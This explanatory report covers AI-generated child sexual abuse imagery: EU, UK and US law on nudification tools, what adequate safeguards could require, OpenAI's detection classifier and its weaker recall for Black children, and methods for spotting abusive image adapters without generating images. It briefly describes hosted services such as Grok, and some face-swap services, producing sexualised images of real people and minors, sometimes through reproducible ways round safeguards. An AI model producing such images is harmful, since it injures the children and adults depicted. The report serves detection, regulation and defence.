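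In the week before the ban began, 81 members of the European Parliament warned that Belgium, Austria and Croatia lacked a proper framework for enforcing it, according to The Brussels Times' *EU ban on AI nudification tools takes effect* (2026). Benton's *The EU ban on sexualised AI deepfake apps takes effect* (2026) reports that the Commission has asked Apple, Google and Meta how they keep nudification apps off their platforms.

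### What "adequate" could require

The regulation's examples of safeguards include cleaned training data, refusal training, filters on requests and results, limits on use, and ways to detect and report abuse. A provider need not adopt all of them. Its safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or make it sufficiently unlikely. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until 8 January 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026).

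A company that adds a photo editor to its messaging app might receive 10,000 requests a month to turn photographs of children into abuse images. If it relied on refusal training that stopped 90% of them, 1,000 would still succeed. After Grok, the company could hardly call these failures unforeseeable, and anyone could reproduce them by trying a few times. Other hosted services already check uploads and finished pictures. Refusal training alone would probably not be adequate.

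The company now adds two checks. One recognises 97% of photographs of children and blocks any edit to their bodies or clothing. The other catches 87% of forbidden results. These are roughly the rates that OpenAI measured for its own checks on children's photographs and on forbidden pictures in general. If all three safeguards failed independently, about four pictures a month would get through:

10,000 × 0.10 × 0.03 × 0.13 ≈ 4

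If the safeguards shared a weakness that let 1% of the requests past all of them, at least 100 requests would get through. The regulation sets no acceptable number. Even an average of four might be too many if all four came from one method that worked nearly every time, because that outcome would still be reproducible.

If someone then reports such a method, the company has to fix the problem, and blocking only the exact wording in the report would be a weak response if small variations still worked. A provider that controls its service can also close accounts, look for similar attempts and test the fix. Doing these things quickly would give it a much better case than a company with the same failure rate that ignored reports.

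Safeguards must also be reasonable for the particular system. In a messaging app, occasionally blocking a harmless edit of an adult's photograph seems a minor drawback. Hospitals have a legitimate need to show bodies, so their imaging systems might need different controls, such as strict limits on access.

The test is harder to apply to open-weight models, because their developers cannot monitor users or fix downloaded copies. Under the regulation, these limits count in deciding whether a correction is reasonable. The regulation does not define "significant technical modification". A developer could hardly rely on a separate filter, because switching it off takes so little effort. Fine-tuning is less clear. If regulators treat small adapters as significant modifications, the original developer will be responsible for much less. Otherwise, developers may find it very difficult to release capable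 image models openly in the EU.

### UK law

England and Wales already banned making, possessing and distributing AI-generated CSAM. The Crime and Policing Act 2026 also makes it a crime to create, possess or distribute a "CSA image generator", which can be a program or an online service. The Serious Crime Act 2015 offence of possessing manuals for making CSAM now covers instructions for making it with AI.

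Mai and colleagues explain that the offence for image generators covers tools that someone made in order to produce CSAM, not every tool that can produce it. It would probably not apply to a general-purpose product like Grok without evidence of that intention. The EU's second condition could apply to such a product even without that evidence.

The Online Safety Act 2023 separately requires platforms to take proportionate measures to keep users from encountering CSAM and reasonable steps to remove it once they know about it. Under Ofcom's guidance, these duties also cover links to CSAM.

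### US federal law and the Take It Down Act

Federal law covers AI-generated CSAM less completely, mainly because the Supreme Court has limited bans on purely synthetic images. Federal law also has no specific offence for image generators or instructions.

| | England and Wales | US federal law |
|---|---|---|
| Creating or distributing AI-generated CSAM | Illegal | Illegal, within constitutional limits |
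| Possessing it | Illegal | Illegal if it shows an identifiable real child, is indistinguishable from a real child or is obscene |
| AI tools made to produce it | Illegal to create, possess or distribute | No specific offence |
| Instructions for producing it | Illegal to possess | No specific offence |
| Authorised testing of AI models | Legal defence enacted but not yet operational | No exemption |

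Some states have filled part of the gap. Texas bans developing or distributing AI systems with the sole intent of producing CSAM, and Tennessee bans tools designed to produce it. Minnesota's law is closer to the EU's. It forbids anyone who controls a website, program or other service from letting users nudify an identifiable person, whatever the service is for. It exempts tools that require substantial technical or artistic skill from the user.

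The Take It Down Act of 2025 makes it a federal crime to distribute intimate images of identifiable people without consent, including AI-generated ones, but not to create or possess them. (The Act is separate from NCMEC's Take It Down service.) The Act covers children only if they are identifiable, so it does not apply to images of wholly invented children.

Since May 2026, the Act has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request and to make reasonable efforts to find identical copies. The Federal Trade Commission enforces this duty. Had it been in force in January, victims would have had a stronger claim against X. But it applies only after the harm has occurred and someone has found and reported the image, and altered copies may stay online. An older law requires platforms that learn of CSAM to report it to NCMEC.

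### Who may test the models

The UK's testing defence, in section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026, lets the government authorise organisations to test whether an AI system can produce CSAM or non-consensual intimate images of adults. Once the defence is in operation, an approved tester could measure a safeguard's real failure rate instead of relying on a proxy concept.

The United States has no equivalent exemption, so outside researchers there cannot directly test X's assurance about Grok's protections for minors.

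The EU regulation allows testing for compliance with the ban, but only where national law recognises a "without right" defence, which covers people with a legitimate reason to handle the material. The regulation does not create this defence. Providers in countries without one must show that their safeguards work but may not be allowed to run the most direct test.

Even with legal permission, testers would still have to report weaknesses without teaching offenders how to exploit them. In computer security, researchers usually report a flaw to the product's maker first and publish after the maker has fixed it. Mai and colleagues point out that no central body coordinates such reports for AI abuse. Makers of nudification services also have no wish to fix the problem, because they profit from it, and a private warning could help them avoid detection.

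### What prosecutors would have to prove

Laws based on intention protect the developers of general-purpose models, but they can be difficult to enforce. Mai and colleagues found no prosecutions over image generators in either England and Wales or the United States. If police seize a computer containing an image model, they may find no advertisements, file names or requests that reveal why its owner had it. Evidence that the model can produce CSAM does not prove that someone made it for that purpose. Investigators could try to show that the model is specialised by auditing it without generating images, but courts have not yet decided how much such evidence is enough.

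Responsibility is also harder to assign when a system combines several parts that may each have an ordinary use but together produce abuse images. A law written for a single illegal generator may not cover any of the parts, and investigators need a way to measure what each one contributed.

The law could also treat the model itself as an illegal image. In both jurisdictions, official guidance treats data that can be converted into an image as equivalent to the image. This works for a compressed file, which contains a particular picture, but a model usually stores patterns learned from many pictures. In one experiment, researchers checked 350,000 of the most frequently repeated training images and recovered only 109 near-copies, or about 0.03%. Small adapters trained on a few pictures may retain more, but researchers have studied them less.

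Bans on nudification are complicated by the legitimate uses of many of the same editing functions. Mai and colleagues cite a test of 155 face-swapping services in which 70% complied with requests for nude results and 30% refused because of some safeguard. An app store could not have told the two groups apart by the words "face swap" alone. Testing the services directly shows more clearly which ones comply, but it risks creating illegal images, and testers would need legal authority to use images of children.

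## 2026: detecting abuse images and the models made to produce them

In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that detects abuse images no hotline has recorded, and published the first account of such a tool's accuracy. The classifier missed a much larger share of abuse images tagged as Black than of those tagged with other racial groups. Earlier that year, two research teams found ways to identify, without generating any images, adapters made to produce abuse images. One team's method caught all 126 abusive adapters in its tests but also flagged some harmless ones.

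### How a classifier finds new images

NCMEC, the US hotline, offers a hash list for AI-generated abuse images, according to OpenAI's developer guide *Build with child safety in mind*. But an image gets onto the list only after someone has found and reported it.

A classifier learns from labelled pictures to give abusive ones high scores. The platform then flags every new picture that scores above a threshold, including pictures that nobody has reported. Kale and colleagues explain that developers can get limited, secure access to abusive pictures for training through hotlines.

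Lowering the threshold raises recall, the share of abuse images caught, but usually lowers precision, the share of flags that are right.

Suppose users upload 1,000,000 images, of which 100 are abusive. The classifier has a recall of 85% and wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless images. It finds 85 of the abuse images and misses 15. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,900 harmless images, so its precision is 85 / 1,085, or about 8%. In general, if *p* is the share of images that are abusive, *r* is the recall and *f* is the false-alarm rate:

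precision = (*r* × *p*) / (*r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

The next table compares this example with two other invented examples. In one, the platform raises the threshold. In the other, it keeps the original threshold but abuse images are 100 times as common.

| Per million uploads | Recall | False-alarm rate | Abuse images found | Harmless images flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 abuse images | 85% | 0.1% | 85 | 1,000 | 8% |
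| 100 abuse images, higher threshold | 60% | 0.01% | 60 | 100 | 38% |
| 10,000 abuse images | 85% | 0.1% | 8,500 | 990 | 90% |

The higher threshold removes nine-tenths of the false alarms, but the classifier misses 40 abuse images instead of 15. Precision is higher in the last row than in the first because a larger share of the images show abuse, not because the classifier is better.

At 8% precision, reviewers have to look at about 13 flagged images to find each abusive one. This takes time and exposes them to disturbing material, but without review a platform might close innocent people's accounts or report them to the police. OpenAI's guide recommends human review of the most serious and most confident flags. Google's Content Safety API, another tool for finding new abuse images, gives each image a priority for review, so reviewers can start with the most likely cases.

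### OpenAI's classifier

On 16 November, OpenAI announced its classifier, which approved organisations can use for free. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Releases Free CSAM Detection Tool and ChatGPT Warnings* (2026) reports that NCMEC helped design, train and evaluate it. OpenAI says it is the first widely available classifier with a separate signal for whether an abuse image may be AI-generated.

OpenAI compared the new classifier with the tool it was already using on images users had uploaded. It estimated that the new classifier would flag 48% fewer images while finding about the same number of abusive ones, which would make each flag about twice as likely to be right. For example, if the old tool flagged 1,000 images and 100 were abusive, the new one would flag 520 to find the same 100, and precision would rise from 10% to 19%.

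This helps reviewers, who would look at about half as many pictures to find the same amount of abuse. But it doesn't mean that the new classifier finds abuse the old one missed. The comparison also doesn't give the absolute precision, which could have risen from 1% to 2%, for example, or from 40% to 77%.

Three companies tested the classifier before its release, and each reported a different kind of result:

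- At fal, which hosts image and video models for other businesses, reviewers confirmed 72% of the high-confidence flags as new abuse images.
- At invideo AI, a video-making service, one in four flagged cases led to a ban.
- SafetyKit, a content-moderation company, found that the classifier detected 90% of cases involving drawings or animations that sexualise children.

The figure from fal is a high precision. The classifier in the earlier example would reach 72% precision only if about 3,000 of every million uploads were abusive. Fal counted only the flags with the highest scores, which probably explains much of the difference. Abuse may also be more common among the images it checks than on an ordinary social network. Invideo AI's ban rate is harder to interpret because it depends on the company's rules as well as on whether the flags were right. SafetyKit's figure is a recall for drawings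 and animations, so it doesn't count harmless cartoons that the classifier flagged.

OpenAI also added warnings to ChatGPT that tell people who try to find abuse material about the consequences and where to get help. OpenAI deletes the conversation and pauses the person's access for 24 hours, and repeated attempts can lead to a closed account or a report to the authorities. A mistaken 24-hour pause does much less harm than a mistaken ban, so OpenAI can accept more false positives when it triggers the warning.

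### Who the classifier misses

The model card that OpenAI (2026) published with the classifier explains how the company built and tested it. ROOST's *More Ways to Protect Children with Coop and a Milestone for Transparency* (2026) calls it the first model card for any CSAM classifier. ROOST develops free safety software and made the classifier available in one of its products at launch. The card reports weaker results for the youngest children and for some demographic groups. OpenAI had not tested the classifier on video and warns that precision on real traffic can differ greatly from precision on the test images.

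The largest published gap in detection is between racial groups. *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026) reports that the main signal caught about 61.3% of the abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other racial groups in the test.

The gap looks even larger when measured by missed images. The classifier missed about 39 of every 100 abuse images tagged as Black, compared with 10 to 16 for the other groups. Abuse images tagged as Black were therefore about two and a half to four times as likely to go undetected.

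An overall average can hide such a gap. If a tenth of the test images were tagged as Black and the classifier caught 87% of the rest, its overall recall would be 84.4%, less than three percentage points below its recall for the other groups.

Rodriguez and colleagues say that images of abuse involving Black children could be more likely to go undetected if the test images resemble real cases. They also point out that the card uses US racial categories, which don't measure how people look. The cause is unclear. The training data may have contained too few images of Black children, or the tagged images may have differed in other ways, such as lighting or the type of abuse.

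A platform could lower its threshold to catch more images of Black children, but this would also produce more false alarms for everyone. Using a lower threshold only for Black children would require a second classifier to guess each child's race, which would add errors. If a shortage of examples is the cause, improving the training data would be a better solution. The gap in detection matters most for new images, because hash matching can still find known ones.

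### What other vendors publish

According to Rodriguez and colleagues, other developers of such classifiers publish no model cards, so outsiders cannot tell whether their tools are fairer than OpenAI's. Researchers have found similar gaps in text moderation and in other image filters, so competing classifiers probably have them too. Tools trained on other collections, such as the UK's police database, probably perform differently.

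Companies have reasons not to disclose how their classifiers fail. A frank account invites criticism and possibly lawsuits, and the first company to publish has no competitors' figures to set beside its own. ROOST calls this a "tragedy of first movers". Its software now shows a model card for every detection tool it includes, with empty fields where the vendor has published nothing.

Rodriguez and colleagues credit OpenAI with exposing the gap but expect it to investigate the causes and show improvement. They argue that publishing such figures has reduced racial bias in other kinds of image recognition. Their praise is not wholly independent, since one of them, Camille François, works at ROOST. That connection makes their criticism more persuasive, because ROOST, as a launch partner, has little to gain from drawing attention to the classifier's worst result.

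OpenAI's figures also need independent confirmation. The model card calls for shared benchmarks, which would test every vendor's classifier on the same images. No standard test set exists, because most researchers are not allowed to hold the images. ROOST has started its own study, led by Rebecca Portnoff, of how accurate the available tools are. She has worked at Thorn, which sells one of those tools, so the study will be more convincing if other researchers can check its methods.

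### Adapters made for abuse

A platform's image classifier can't check pictures that people make at home with open-weight models, but websites that share models can inspect an adapter before anyone downloads it.

An adapter is small because it does not replace the model. Each layer of a model multiplies its input by a large grid of numbers, *W*. The adapter leaves *W* alone and adds a correction, Δ*W*, stored as two narrow grids, *B* and *A*:

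adapted layer = *W* + Δ*W*, where Δ*W* = *B* × *A*

If *W* has 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, it contains a million numbers, while a *B* with 16 columns and an *A* with 16 rows contain 32,000 in total. Most people use adapters for harmless purposes, such as imitating an artistic style, but offenders have made some that target particular children, including victims of earlier abuse.

Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues (2026) note in *Evaluation without Generation* that users of one platform trained hundreds of thousands of adapters in a single month. Checking each adapter by generating images would be slow and, for CSAM, usually illegal.

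Reading the uploader's description is legal but unreliable. Africa, Heine and colleagues surveyed 63,288 image adapters on a large model-sharing platform in *Detecting CSAM Text-to-Image LoRAs From Weights* (2026). Only 21% contained a detailed training record, and another 45% included little more than the base model and the length of training. Uploaders also write the descriptions themselves, so someone sharing an abusive adapter has an incentive to mislabel it.

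### Testing an adapter's response to noise

Suriyakumar and colleagues, who work at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, Boston University and Thorn, developed a method called Gaussian probing. It uses the random noise from which an image generator starts but leaves out the written request and the finished picture:

1. The auditor loads the adapter into its base model and feeds the model random noise, without a written request.
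2. As the model processes the noise, the program records the numbers that appear inside selected layers. It never converts them into a picture.
3. The program repeats this with many samples of noise and averages the results. This gives a list of numbers that summarises how the adapter has changed the model.
4. A simple classifier, trained on adapters whose purpose is known, uses this list to estimate whether the new adapter is abusive.

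If *H*(*j*, *t*) is the list recorded for noise sample *j* at step *t*, with *m* samples and *T* steps, the summary is the plain average:

summary = (1 / (*m* × *T*)) × Σ *H*(*j*, *t*)

This can work because a model's internal numbers reflect what a picture will show before the picture exists. An adapter trained on one kind of content shifts those numbers in a consistent direction. An earlier method for auditing without generation needed sample images of the forbidden content, so it can't be used for CSAM. The team decided against tuning the noise to make abusive adapters easier to recognise, because doing so might lead the model to generate an illegal image.

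They first tried the method on adult pornography. After screening all the pictures with Thorn's tools to remove any CSAM, they trained 1,000 adapters on seven collections of harmless pictures and 1,000 on three collections of pornography. Probing separated the two groups well, even when the test adapters came from collections that the classifier had not seen.

The team then checked whether the classifier was recognising the content of the pictures or the collection they came from. A good detector should distinguish pornography from harmless pictures, but not one harmless collection from another. Probing passed this check on two of the three base models, but on the third it seemed to use both kinds of information. A simpler method, which fed compressed versions of the adapter's numbers directly to a classifier, often recognised the collection as well.

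For the main test, authorised organisations gave the team access to real adapters specialised for CSAM. The researchers never held these adapters or the images used to make them. The team compared the CSAM adapters with about 1,000 public ones, some harmless and some made for adult pornography. In the table, letters stand for the three base models, and the fourth column is calculated from the counts.

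| Base model | Abusive adapters | Caught | Lowest detection rate that fits the result | Harmless adapters wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 18 | 18 | 85% | under 1% |
| B | 34 | 34 | 92% | under 1% |
| C | 74 | 74 | 96% | 4.21% |

The method caught every abusive adapter, but the samples were small. A method that catches only 85% of abusive adapters would still have about a 5% chance of catching all 18 (0.85¹⁸ ≈ 0.05). Suriyakumar and colleagues warn against taking the result as proof of near-perfect detection in everyday use. The WebWire press release *New method aims to keep kids safe from illegal AI-generated content* describes the method as 100% accurate at identifying abusive adapters, which is true of its recall in this test but leaves out the false alarms.

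Base model C had the most false alarms, possibly because the team could use only four noise samples for it, compared with 512 for each of the others. Computing costs and security rules limited the number.

The classifier also labelled roughly 2% to 4% of the adult adapters as abusive. Some of these labels may be correct, because the adapters' makers could have trained them partly on abuse images. Suriyakumar and colleagues recommend further inspection, but it is hard to see how a platform could do this conclusively. A reviewer can check a flagged image by looking at it, but checking a flagged adapter that way would mean generating images, which the platform is not allowed to do.

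The number of false alarms grows with the number of uploads. If people uploaded 100,000 adapters to a website in a month and 100 were abusive, a detector that caught all 100 and wrongly flagged 1% of the others would produce about 1,100 flags. Only 9% of those flags would be right. At base model C's false-alarm rate, about 2% would be right. The website could still refuse to host everything it flagged, since losing a place to share an art style is a small harm to someone flagged by mistake, but it would need much stronger evidence to report an uploader to the police.

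### Reading an adapter without running it

Africa and colleagues, at the UK's AI Security Institute, examine the correction Δ*W* directly, without running the model. Their method finds the strongest change that the correction makes to a layer's output.

In the simplest case, an adapter responds to one pattern *a* in a layer's input by adding one direction *w* to its output. If γ is the strength of the change and *x* is the input, then:

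Δ*W* × *x* = γ × (*a* · *x*) × *w*

Suppose *w* is (0.6, 0.8), *a* is (1, 0) and γ is 5. For the input (2, 7), the adapter adds 5 × 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (6, 8). For the input (1, 3), it adds (3, 4), which has the same direction but a different size. A real adapter mixes several such changes. A standard calculation called singular value decomposition separates them and ranks them by strength. The team took the strongest output direction from each layer, joined these directions into one list per adapter and trained a classifier on the lists.

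They tested this only on harmless adapters, using the age of the people shown as a proxy concept. They trained 957 adapters, 300 of them on AI-generated faces of children, young people or adults. The others covered plants and animals, scenes, objects, textures and views of land from above.

Africa and colleagues measured accuracy with the AUROC. For a detector of children's faces, this is the chance that a randomly chosen child adapter scores higher than a randomly chosen adapter of another kind. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. They also ran a version of Gaussian probing on the same adapters.

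| Task | AUROC, reading the adapter | AUROC, Gaussian probing |
|---|---|---|
| Tell child, youth and adult faces apart | 0.993 | 0.967 |
| Tell one genus from another | 0.987 | 0.860 |
| Tell all seven subject categories apart | 0.976 | 0.986 |

Combining the two methods raised the score on the last task to between 0.993 and 0.995, so each seems to detect something the other misses. The comparison probably understates how well probing works, because Africa and colleagues recorded the model's response in one layer, whereas Suriyakumar and colleagues had needed several layers for the best results.

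The number of false alarms a platform would get depends on the detection threshold, so it cannot be inferred from a high AUROC. The team therefore applied the age detector to 627 harmless adapters unrelated to faces and to 100 adapters of people without age labels. The detector did not confidently assign any of them to an age group. Zero errors in 627 is still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 0.5%, or 500 false alarms among 100,000 similar uploads.

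The team also trained 270 further adapters on mixtures of adult and child faces. The larger the share of child faces in an adapter's training data, the more confidently the detector labelled it as a child adapter. This is encouraging because the detector had not been trained on any mixed adapters.

But the age detector, if it works properly, should also flag harmless adapters, such as those for picture-book characters. A website would therefore need a second detector for sexual content. Even then, adapters that combine children with sexual content might behave differently from the proxies, and Africa and colleagues acknowledge that their results do not guarantee success on such adapters. Their method also needs a separate detector for each base model.

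The two studies fill gaps in each other's evidence. Suriyakumar and colleagues tested real abusive adapters, but only 126 of them, and most researchers cannot repeat the test because they are not allowed to handle the adapters. Africa and colleagues used far more adapters, which other researchers can lawfully recreate, but none was abusive. The natural next step is for an authorised organisation to try the British method on real abusive adapters. The method needs no specialised processors, so a hotline or police force with little money could run it.

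### What model-sharing websites do

Model-sharing websites generally prohibit models that can produce CSAM. To enforce this, they mostly rely on descriptions, tags, user reports and checks on sample pictures. Kale and colleagues report that enforcement varies and that the websites less often test models for weaknesses themselves.

One large website altered its own online generator with concept erasure to try to prevent it from producing CSAM. According to Suriyakumar and colleagues, the site still relies on users or outsiders to notify it of harmful models. People may have downloaded the models by then.

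Screening each adapter at upload would close part of this gap. WebWire presents this as a possibility for platforms, not an established practice. A platform could sensibly screen every new adapter automatically, hold back those with high scores, and compare them with their descriptions, sample pictures and the uploader's other files. It could pass the worst cases to a hotline or the police. False alarms would also do less damage this way, since most uploaders would notice only a delay.

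Another approach is to make base models harder to adapt for abuse. Researchers have built experimental "self-destructing" models, which lose their usefulness when someone trains them for a forbidden task. Kale and colleagues point out that developing such methods often requires examples of the forbidden task, which the law prohibits in the case of sexual images of minors. A useful safeguard would also have to block the combination of children and sexual content without blocking adapters for either one alone, a problem researchers have hardly explored.

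### What these tools do not detect

**Models shared privately.** A website can screen only the adapters uploaded to it, so offenders who exchange files directly avoid this check. Both auditing methods could still help police examine a seized computer, where models may come with no description of their purpose. But the methods recognise only adapters trained directly on the harmful content, and a model can become able to produce abuse images in other ways.

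**Edited images of real children.** A classifier may flag an edited photograph without showing what happened to the child. Kale and colleagues explain that partial edits make it hard to tell whether an image shows current abuse, a victim police have already found, or a fabrication. Flagging an image as AI-generated could even mislead investigators into thinking that no real child was involved. Labels that record which parts of a picture AI has changed would help, but they must remain intact when people alter the file or the model. A classifier trained on the legal definition of CSAM may also miss edits like Grok's pictures of children in swimwear.

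**Safeguards that nobody may test directly.** A developer can work with a hotline to test a classifier on real abuse images, which is how OpenAI discovered that its classifier misses so many images of Black children. Most developers have no equivalent way to test an image generator, so a generator could pass every test with adult nudity and still have an unnoticed weakness that affects only sexual images of minors.

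## 2023 to 2026: what hotline and survey figures show

The available counts can't show whether safeguards have reduced the amount of abuse material, because hotlines count only what people find and report. The British hotline IWF found more AI-generated abuse images in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025. Its US counterpart, NCMEC, received 1.5 million AI-related reports in 2025, but about three-quarters of them concerned suspected abuse images that companies had found in training data.

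### How the IWF finds and classifies images

IWF analysts search for abuse material and check reports from the public. They grade AI-generated images that look like real photographs from Category A, the most severe, to Category C, which covers nude or partly nude sexual posing. They put cartoons and other unrealistic images in a separate group. According to IWF's *AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Imagery*, the hotline adds the realistic images to its lists of digital fingerprints and web addresses and tries to get the images taken down.

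Analysts used to recognise many AI images by their polished look. This stopped working in 2025, because many now resemble ordinary, badly lit snapshots. According to IWF's *Harm without limits* (2026), its experts can often identify an AI image only because they know the child and know the scene never happened. An AI image of an unknown child may therefore enter the statistics as a photograph.

The count thus depends on three things:

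images counted = images made × share that analysts find × share they recognise as AI-generated

Suppose offenders made a million images in one year, and analysts found 1% of them and recognised 80% of those, for a count of 8,000. If offenders made two million the next year, and analysts again found 1% but recognised only 40% of those, the count would still be 8,000.

### The IWF's counts

The IWF's 2023 figure came from a single forum on the dark web, which people reach with anonymising software. Ó Ciardha and colleagues report that analysts found more than 20,000 suspected AI-generated images there in one month. Of the images the analysts assessed, 27% were illegal under UK law. The figure isn't comparable with the later annual counts because it came from a special investigation.

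The table combines figures from the IWF's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material (CSAM)* with the 2026 count reported in *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Images Surge 40%* (Pandey, 2026). The 2024 image count is calculated from the IWF's two-year total.

| Period | Realistic AI images | Realistic AI videos | Reports containing either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 6,994 | 13 | 193 |
| 2025 | 4,586 | 3,443 | 491 |
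| First half of 2026 | 6,310 | – | – |

The 2026 figure covers only still images from the first six months of the year. It is about 40% higher than the total for all of 2025, but 2025 was a low year for stills, with about a third fewer than 2024. It is slightly lower than the total for all of 2024. If the second half of 2026 matches the first, the year's total will be about 12,600, far more than in either earlier year.

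The growth from 2024 to 2025 depends on what is counted. Reports rose by 154%, videos by more than 26,000%, and images and videos together by only about 14%. One report can contain a single picture or hundreds. The percentage for videos is so large mainly because the IWF had found only 13 in 2024.

AI material is still a small part of what the IWF handles, making up 1% of the 449,298 abuse images that analysts recorded in 2025. The hotline confirmed 312,030 reports that year, according to Irish Examiner's *AI used to generate thousands more child abuse videos in 2025* (2026), and fewer than 0.2% of them contained realistic AI material. Even a perfect safeguard against AI-generated images would therefore have barely changed the IWF's totals. But analysts placed 65% of the AI videos in Category A, the most severe category, compared with 43% of other abuse videos.

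### What NCMEC's 1.5 million reports contain

According to NCMEC's *Generative AI (GAI)*, reports with some connection to generative AI rose from 4,700 in 2023 to 67,000 in 2024 and 1.5 million in 2025.

The reporting form has a single "Generative AI" box, and Pfefferkorn found that companies tick it for different reasons. A user may have generated an abuse image, typed a request for one, or uploaded an existing one to a chatbot. The company may also have found known abuse images in its training data.

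This ambiguity led many people to misread the figures for early 2025. NCMEC's *Spike in online crimes against children a wake up call* (2025) counted 6,835 AI-related reports in the first half of 2024 and 440,419 in the same period of 2025. Kale and colleagues, among others, took these to be reports of AI-generated material. But 380,000 of them came from Amazon's scans of training data, and none of those were about AI-generated images. Amazon's reports made up 86% of NCMEC's total, or 78% of the 485,000 that The New York Times had published.

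NCMEC first broke down the full-year figure in March 2026, in *The Work Never Stops*. The shares in the table are calculated from NCMEC's rounded numbers.

| What the 2025 reports concerned | Reports | Share of 1.5 million |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's scans of training data | 1,100,000 | 73% |
| Abuse images that other companies found in training data | 12,000 | 0.8% |
| Users putting an existing abuse file into an AI tool, with no written request | 145,000 | 10% |
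| Users trying to generate abuse images from an uploaded file and a written request | 30,000 | 2% |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated CSAM | 7,000 | 0.5% |
| Other uses, such as abusive chats | 3,000 | 0.2% |
| AI involved in some unknown way | 133,000 | 9% |

Only the 7,000 reports in the fifth row clearly concern actual AI-generated images. The true number is probably higher, since some of the uploads and unexplained cases must also have led to new images. Even if all of them did, newly generated images would account for at most about a quarter of the 1.5 million reports.

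NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a figure of 182,000 for offenders "possessing, generating or attempting to generate" AI-generated CSAM. This is the sum of three rows, and four-fifths of it comes from users who put existing abuse files into AI tools. NCMEC says in one place that these users altered the files and in another that they engaged with or altered them, so some of them may not have made anything new.

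AI-related reports to NCMEC rose even without Amazon's. Amazon's AI division sent 30,759 reports in 2024. If all of them counted as AI-related, reports from everyone else rose from about 36,000 that year to about 400,000 in 2025. Pfefferkorn concluded in January 2026 that there had never been a massive increase in AI-generated CSAM, partly because an NCMEC official had described the other companies' reports as very few. That conclusion looks too strong given the later breakdown, although a third of the non-Amazon reports lack an explanation of how AI was involved.

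The box also misses AI-generated material. From 2023 to 2025, NCMEC's staff labelled more than 158,000 images and videos as AI-generated, while the companies that sent in files labelled just over 11,000. The 158,000 files are better evidence about generated material than the 1.5 million reports, because NCMEC's staff assessed the files.

### Surveys of young people

Surveys can reach victims who never contact a hotline. Kale and colleagues cite a Thorn survey in which 1 in 17 US teenagers aged 13 to 17, or about 6%, said they had been victims of deepfake nude images. They don't give the sample size or the wording of the question, which both affect how to interpret the figure. If the survey used a random sample of 1,000, sampling error would give a range of about 4.4% to 7.3%. The figure may also miss teenagers who don't know that a fake of them exists, and it may include pictures that would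 not meet the legal definition of CSAM.

Even 4% of US teenagers would be hundreds of thousands of people, while NCMEC knows of just over 275 identified victims of AI-generated CSAM since 2023. The figures measure different things, but the gap suggests that very few cases among classmates reach a hotline.

In another Thorn survey, 1 in 10 minors said they knew of peers who had used AI to make explicit images of other children. This doesn't mean that a tenth of children have done so. If one pupil in a school of 500 makes such a picture and everyone hears about it, the other 499 can truthfully answer yes.

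Figures on sexual extortion also depend on the wording. In a US survey, 13% of victims said the offender had used AI to make the blackmail material. In an Australian survey, 41% said someone had digitally manipulated the material, a category that includes ordinary photo editing. In a study of financial extortion reports to NCMEC, cited by Ó Ciardha and colleagues, 11% of the reports with identifiable tactics involved threats with fabricated sexual images.

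British children can report sexual images of themselves through Report Remove, a service run by the IWF and the helpline Childline. In the first half of 2026 it received 420 reports in which the child believed the image was fake, compared with 397 in all of 2025. CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026) notes that some of the images may not have been made with AI. By the end of June, the service had acted on 268 reports of confirmed CSAM that involved suspected fakes, according to ESCB's *Hundreds of British under 18s reporting nude or sexual imagery of themselves*. The rise may partly reflect wider use of the service, since its reports of sexual extortion also passed the 2025 total within six months.

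### Which tools the material comes from

No source identifies which tools made the images in these counts. The IWF does not routinely record this, and the files often contain no reliable trace of the tool. The evidence about which tools were used is indirect, and each kind comes from a different group of offenders.

In dark-web communities, the evidence points to open-weight models. The IWF calls open-source systems the "tool of choice" for offenders, based on what its analysts read in forums. In December 2025 one forum offered 202 models, including some made to imitate known victims. Some forums ban people who use hosted services to make abuse images, because members fear that a provider could identify them. But members of these forums are unusually careful to stay anonymous, so their habits may not be typical.

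Among young people who told Thorn they had made deepfake nudes of others, 70% had downloaded the undressing app from their device's app store, Safer by Thorn reports. In a survey of law-enforcement professionals, 56% had encountered cases in which someone used such a tool on a minor. Neither survey shows which model an app ran on. Many undressing apps build on open-weight models, so the two categories overlap.

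NCMEC's figures mostly reflect hosted services, because no company reports what people generate with models on their own computers. OpenAI sent about 75,000 of the AI-related reports in the first half of 2025. Companies also report attempts they block, so this figure doesn't show that OpenAI's products are a major source of abuse images. A hosted service with weak safeguards can still produce a great deal of harmful material, as Grok did in January 2026. The IWF has also found companion chatbot sites that generate illegal images, and members of the public had reached these sites through advertisements on mainstream social media.

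### Why the numbers rose

The number of videos most likely rose because offenders made more of them. In 2024 IWF analysts found almost 7,000 AI images but only 13 videos, so they were already looking in places where offenders shared AI material. Several open video models came out in 2025, and analysts then found thousands of videos. The IWF cautions that its totals also depend on where analysts search and what the public reports. It suggests that some offenders switched from stills to video, which would help explain why the number of images fell in 2025.

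Better detection and labelling explain much more of NCMEC's rise. NCMEC had no option to mark files as AI-generated until October 2023, so the 2023 figure is a poor baseline. Amazon set up its reporting channel in 2024, and its scans added over a million reports the next year.

Wider reporting duties probably explain little of the rise in AI-related reports, because US companies already had to report CSAM, whether AI-generated or not. The REPORT Act of 2024 added duties to report online enticement and child sex trafficking. NCMEC attributes the rise in platforms' trafficking reports, from 8,480 in 2023 to 105,877 in 2025, to the Act.

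### What the counts imply for safeguards

Successful safeguards can raise these numbers, as Amazon's scans did. A hosted service that blocks all abusive requests would still report the people who made them. NCMEC's 30,000 reports of attempts show that hosted services detect some abuse, but not how many attempts succeeded or went unnoticed.

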